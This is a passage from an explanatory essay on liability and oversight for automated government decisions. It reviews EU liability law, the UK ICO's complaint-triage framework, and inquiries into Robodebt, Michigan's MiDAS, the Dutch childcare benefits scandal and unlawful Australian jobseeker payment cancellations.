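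However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work, and not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A patient injured by faulty hospital software can claim under it, but the woman with R700 in her account could not recover the lost money if she lived in Europe and software wrongly refused her a benefit. The directive makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, but an agency or bank is not liable under it merely for using the software to make a decision.

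A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have let courts order organisations to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that an organisation's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission gave the example of a job applicant who had suffered discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Someone harmed by an automated decision must now usually rely on national law or on the GDPR's right to compensation, which requires proof that a breach of data protection law caused the damage.

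### Suing a government

Most of the cases above concern companies, and public bodies are harder to hold liable. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities. Germany generally forbids such fines, while France allows them. In January 2026, the French employment agency France Travail was fined €5 million for failing to secure job seekers' information, according to Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead*. American states usually cannot be sued for damages in federal court unless they consent or Congress has validly removed their immunity.

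Even where a public body must pay, the theory of deterrence fits it poorly. A company that pays a fine has less money for its owners, who can replace its managers, whereas a government agency pays with public money. Daryl Levinson, a law professor, argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political incentives rather than financial ones, so damages will deter officials only if voters or ministers care about the payments. This may be too pessimistic about an agency with a fixed budget, whose managers will notice losing millions. But they could make up the money by cutting the staff who check decisions.

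Compensation has an advantage over a fine because it at least reaches the people who were harmed. Australia eventually paid settlements to people affected by Robodebt, and Michigan to unemployed people it had falsely accused of fraud.

Small losses are a further obstacle, since a lawyer would cost far more than a month of the South African grant. People can sue together, but a court must be satisfied that it can identify the members of the group. In March 2026 the Minnesota court refused to let patients sue a different UnitedHealth company as a class over HIV prevention coverage, because they had no reliable way to tell who had received the care, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). Automated decisions should be easier to group, since software can record which rule it applied to whom. But an organisation that expects to be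 sued has a reason not to keep such records unless the law requires them.

### A regulator with more complaints than it can investigate

People who cannot afford to sue can complain to a regulator, which has its own investigators and can issue fines. The 171 French drivers took this route, but it has become less promising in Britain. The ICO received 42,315 data protection complaints in 2024–25, about twice as many as in the year before the GDPR took effect. In February 2026 it adopted a framework for sorting them, which Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026) quotes. The ICO first considers how much harm each complaint describes, and also weighs factors such as the number of people affected and whether they are vulnerable. It records some complaints "for information purposes only, without further investigation".

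The ICO gives examples of each level of harm. In one, an employer's records wrongly show that a worker has a criminal conviction, and the employer passes this on to another company where she has applied for a job. The harm is moderate if the employer corrects the mistake within a month, but could be high if she loses the job.

Campaigners say organisations already had little to fear. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) counts more than 220,000 complaints over six years and an average of fewer than seven fines a year, or less than one fine for every 5,000 complaints. The ratio somewhat overstates the ICO's leniency, since many complaints are trivial or unfounded, one fine can deal with a fault that produced hundreds of complaints, and the ICO can also issue orders and reprimands. But Open Rights Group has criticised its policy of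 using reprimands more than fines against public bodies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority issued fines in only 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023.

The ICO replies that complaints are at a record high, its resources are finite, and it can do more good by concentrating on the worst harm. One respondent to its consultation objected that the certainty of enforcement affects compliance more than its severity does. In the formula above, halving the chance of a penalty has the same effect as halving the penalty, but on the respondent's view, halving the chance may reduce compliance more in practice. The ICO does not accept that the framework will lead to widespread violations, and expects faster action on serious cases to encourage compliance.

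Part of the framework does suit faults in decision systems. The ICO will look more closely at an organisation if complaints about it pass a threshold, for which its consultation gave the example of six in two months. This could reveal a pattern that no single complaint would, but it depends on many people complaining to the ICO. In the earlier invented example, 80 people with shared bank accounts complained to the agency. If a tenth of them went on to the ICO, it would receive eight complaints in a year, or between one and two every two months. A large agency might still pass the threshold because of complaints about other matters, but someone would then have to notice the eight.

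A person has few options if the ICO decides not to investigate their complaint further. In *Jason James John Blake v The Information Commissioner*, a man had complained about how the police handled his request for CCTV footage. The ICO told him on 20 February 2026 that it would keep his complaint on record but not investigate in more detail. A tribunal can order the ICO to make progress with a complaint or report the outcome, but it cannot tell the ICO how to investigate or make it take enforcement action, according to Solicitors Journal's *Kennaugh v Information Commissioner*. The person must go to the High Court for that, which is expensive.

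Lawyers disagree about whether the framework is legal. The Court of Appeal has held that the ICO has broad discretion over how far to investigate. Erdos (2025) argues in *Cause for Complaint* that the ICO is still ordinarily expected by law to say how likely it is that the organisation broke the rules, which it cannot do if it only keeps the complaint on file. The ICO maintains that its initial sorting counts as an investigation. In June 2026 Good Law Project and Open Rights Group threatened to sue the ICO if it continued to set aside valid complaints.

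## What official inquiries found when systems failed

An official inquiry can examine how several safeguards performed. It can question ministers under oath, read internal emails and establish who knew about a fault before the public did. Governments and parliaments rarely set one up unless something has gone badly wrong, so inquiries give detailed evidence about failures and almost none about systems that worked. Four failures are especially useful for comparing case reviewers with institutions. Software had largely replaced staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment insurance system, while officials still had a role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the unlawful cancellation of Australian jobseekers' payments.

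### Robodebt and income averaging

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as their earnings rose. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records, which covered much longer periods. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department averaged each person's yearly income and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

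Suppose, with simplified rules, that a student receives A$600 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns nothing for 13 fortnights while she studies. Then she leaves benefits and earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a full-time job for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so:

average income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

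A woman who had no income in any fortnight when she received the benefit owes nothing, even if her average income for the year is over the limit. Averaging can also miss a real debt. A man who stays on the benefit all year and hides A$1,300 earned in a single fortnight owes A$600, but his average is A$50 a fortnight, which is under the limit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, points out that students were particularly likely to be misjudged because the academic year and the tax year differ.

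Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, asking people to explain the mismatch online. If someone did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software averaged their income. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

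The Robodebt royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes it as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. But officers had sometimes averaged income before Robodebt too. A reviewer who only confirmed the arithmetic would have approved the student's debt of A$5,850. The old process protected people mainly because an officer could look for better evidence.

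### Warnings that did not stop Robodebt

In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that raising debts from averaged income did not fit the law. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, sent the head of the Department of Human Services examples of incorrect debts. Staff had noticed the fault, as defenders of case reviewers would expect, but their managers continued the scheme. It was also facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA.

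Appeals helped only the people who brought them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected the use of averaging in numerous decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which publishes its rulings, but instead it corrected the debts in question and kept averaging other people's income. First-tier decisions did not bind the department in other cases, and because they were not published, a person who received a letter in 2018 probably would not have known that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

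Oversight bodies did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but focused on how the department ran and explained the scheme, and did not settle whether averaging was lawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) records that the Commission made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

Two lawsuits forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. When the first claimant sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. In the second case, in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and it stopped raising such debts. Like the American insurers that concede appeals, the government had protected its method for years by giving way in individual cases.

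The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, while compensation came to A$112 million, or about A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants had lacked about what officials had known. This evidence allowed the claimants to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the compensation in the first settlement. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that parliament passed a law on these payments a year later.

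Consequences for individuals were slower and smaller. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the Commission used a sealed chapter to refer people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. In a mistake similar to Robodebt's, the program could spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and conclude that she had worked in weeks when she was unemployed. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so someone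 accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 might have to pay $10,000 plus interest. The state also took money from people's wages and tax refunds, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022).

The agency later reviewed its own findings. An initial review found that 93 per cent of them were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That figure describes findings that no person had checked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The agency's fuller count, from August 2017, separated the two kinds of finding:

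| Who made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

This is one of the few official comparisons of automated and partly human decisions in the same programme. It suggests that staff helped considerably, but the agency did not choose at random which cases they would see, so people who reached a member of staff may have had different sorts of cases from those who never replied. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from a phone call to a click. Even if staff caused the whole difference, the process was a poor safeguard, because they still wrongly accused more than four people in ten.

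The agency had reasons not to check its fraud findings closely. It had cut its staff, and its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million. Appeals might have alerted it to its errors. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, though people who appeal are not typical. But appeals cannot replace a case reviewer if people do not know that there was a decision, and the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified those it accused, so many could not appeal in time.

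A union and several of the accused sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. The parties settled in 2017. Claimants in a second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages. The state argued that they were not entitled to any, and the case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the court ruled for the claimants in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval 15 months later (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

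By then, people had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme that puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. Not all of them could claim a share, because eligibility depended on when the state first took their money (Michigan Public, 2022). People whose wages were seized too early were excluded, although they had suffered the same wrong for longer.

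### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case is the best test of whether having officials involved protects people, because officials investigated families, stopped their payments and demanded the money back. The tax authority used software to score applications for risk. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the software did not show them the reasons for those scores. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the government treated dual nationality as a risk factor and accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

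Many parents had made small mistakes, such as sending a document late, according to DutchNews (2023). Under the authority's interpretation of the law, a parent who could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often more than €10,000. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family from whom the authority demanded €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. The family's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care.

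Officials failed to prevent this partly because some of their review was nominal. An official who could not see why the software had flagged a family had little basis for disagreeing. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blames laws that treated mistakes as fraud, budget cuts that reduced service, and "business cases" that counted on recovering money from claimants. An official who conscientiously followed these laws and policies could do as much damage as the software. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the authority advised it to compensate one group of parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

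Institutions failed as well. Parliament had passed the laws and pressed for tough enforcement. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017, but could not compel it to pay them. The highest court for these cases accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had allowed a more proportionate approach. The inquiry held cabinet, parliament, executive agencies and courts jointly responsible. The Dutch case is hard to use as an argument for institutions over reviewers, or the reverse, because both applied a harsh rule to people who had little chance of being heard.

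DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that an earlier committee reached a similar conclusion in December 2020. The cabinet resigned a month later, the heaviest political consequence in any of the four cases, though Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority because it had immunity. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million and then €3.7 million.

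The government offered victims at least €30,000 each in compensation, partly so that they would not have to wait for a detailed assessment. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 recipients were not victims, which implies that the government misspent €600 million or more. Officials had warned about this. A flat payment reaches people sooner because nobody has to examine every file, but it also reaches people whom an examination would have ruled out. Money also could not undo the worst harm. Courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, and by early 2024 children had returned home in only 23 of the 722 cases in which families had asked for help.

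The inquiry recommended more human contact, including a right to deal with an official in person. It also recommended easier access to legal aid, a larger budget for the data protection regulator, and laws that make the government accountable for discrimination. These proposals assume that officials can help citizens only if the law lets officials take each citizen's circumstances into account.

### A discretion that the software left out

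In Australia, officials did have that power on paper. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't complete other required tasks. Those who do so repeatedly enter a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment, so the person must wait four weeks and reapply. Most jobseekers receive between about A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while researchers estimate the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

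Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to impose the penalty if the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate even when the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon.

The software did not change. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that neither step involved considering whether to cancel. All the cancellations were unlawful, even though a person had looked at every case. Testing whether the program followed its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification was out of date.

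This happened because the employment department's policy team thought its lawyers knew the process was automated, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the missing "must" and said a meeting on the change was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Finland tries to prevent this sort of gap by requiring agencies to record who has checked each automated system against the law, but a record would have helped here only if that person had read the amendment carefully.

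Quality checks missed the fault for the same reason. They tested whether decisions complied with the law, and everyone involved believed that the automation did. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. It made no public announcement at the time and first briefed the Ombudsman in late November. Even after the pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically.

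The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people seeking further compensation had to find old records to prove their losses, although the agencies had made the mistake. People had faced a similar demand for old payslips under Robodebt.

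The second report also describes errors outside the software. Private employment companies set most jobseekers' tasks and record many of their failures, and officials overturned a high share of these companies' decisions. The Ombudsman criticised the department for doing too little with the overturned decisions, even though it could tell from them which companies to examine.

### What the four failures have in common

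| Failure | What staff did | Who noticed | What stopped it | From warning to stop | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Little before the software alleged a debt | Government lawyers, staff, tribunal members | A test case in court | 5 years | Two settlements, findings against 12 officials |
| MiDAS | Nothing in 64% of fraud findings | Claimants and their lawyers | The agency, after a lawsuit | 4 months | $20 million settlement |
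| Dutch childcare benefits | Investigated families and demanded repayment | An internal lawyer, the Ombudsman, journalists | A court's change of mind, under political pressure | 2½ years | Cabinet resigned, compensation, two fines |
| Jobseekers' payments | Judged the excuse but not the penalty | Outside lawyers | The head of the department | 10 months | Compensation for most people affected |

Someone knew about the fault in every case well before the people harmed received any money. Bovens's definition of accountability sets no time limit, so an agency that answers for its conduct nine years later has still answered. For someone living on a benefit, though, the delay can do more damage than the decision. It can also increase the number of people harmed:

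further wrong decisions = wrong decisions per month × months of delay

The Australian jobseekers lost their payments through about 36 unlawful decisions a month. If the decisions were spread evenly, about 360 of the 985 fell in the ten months between the first warning and the pause. The Ombudsman was not sure that the department should have acted on the first warning, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. On that view, about 140 of the decisions were clearly avoidable. An auditor could calculate the same figure for any system whose owner keeps dated records of warnings and repairs, and it would be harder to embellish than a statement that the organisation takes errors seriously.

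The figure should be read with care because the date of the first warning depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for it. The Royal Commission received 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and it traced the warnings about Robodebt to before the scheme began. MiDAS appears to have had the shortest delay partly because its delay is measured from a lawsuit. A similar search of the Michigan agency's emails might well have turned up earlier complaints.

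The cause of each failure is also hard to isolate. Within a couple of years, Robodebt removed officers' checks, applied averaging on a huge scale, made people disprove their debts and multiplied the number of cases about fiftyfold. Michigan combined automation with staff cuts and severe penalties. No inquiry can rerun a scheme with the officers left in place to see whether it would still have failed. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer, because no inquiry counts the times staff raised the alarm about a system that turned out to be fine.

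Politics influences which failures get an inquiry. The New Daily notes that Labor promised the Robodebt commission before winning the 2022 election, so the new government was investigating its opponents' scheme. This does not change the facts about averaging, but a government has less reason to look as hard at its own systems. Sweden's heavily automated agencies have had no comparable scandal, perhaps because their systems are better or because they rarely checked their decisions.

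### Australian reform since Robodebt

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted that it should consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the government still planned for the Attorney-General to develop a framework.

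Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance on drafting laws, *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a law that permits automated decisions will typically treat each one as the decision of a nominated person, usually a minister or the head of an agency. Citizens then know whom to hold responsible, but the head of an agency will not have seen their files. Finland rejected a comparable arrangement. Under the guidance, such laws should also contain transparency requirements and safeguards. A separate duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

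Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more ambitious bill on 7 September 2026. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain decisions to the people affected, and make sure a person could override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

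The employment department (DEWR) has gone back to human decision-makers for some of its penalties. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), it promised that staff would consider a jobseeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness or family violence, before reducing or cancelling their payment because they had not met their obligations. It also promised to remove automation "where required by law". The department reversed the usual shift away from human decision-makers because institutional checks had failed to detect that human judgment was missing.

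The extent of the reversal is disputed. On 26 October 2026 the department resumed two of the paused penalties, including the cancellation of payments to people who do not reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and it expects to resume the rest in early 2027 (DEWR, 2026). *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department cited changes to its software and better guidance and training. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that these cancellations can still happen without human oversight. Both accounts could be true if the department believes that the law allows software to make this type of decision.

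The Antipoverty Centre counts more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, under the rules that have now resumed, compared with about 440 a year of the kind the Ombudsman first investigated (*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026). More staff at Services Australia would not help everyone. A spokesman for the centre told The Point that private employment companies put hundreds of thousands of people's payments on hold each year, before any official sees the case (*Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report*, 2026).

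The 2022 amendment that gave officers their discretion also required the head of the department to issue digital protections for jobseekers, covering matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias. By August 2025, more than three years later, no one had issued them. The department told the Ombudsman that it had postponed the work after the Robodebt report so that the protections would be consistent with the government's wider reform of automated decisions.
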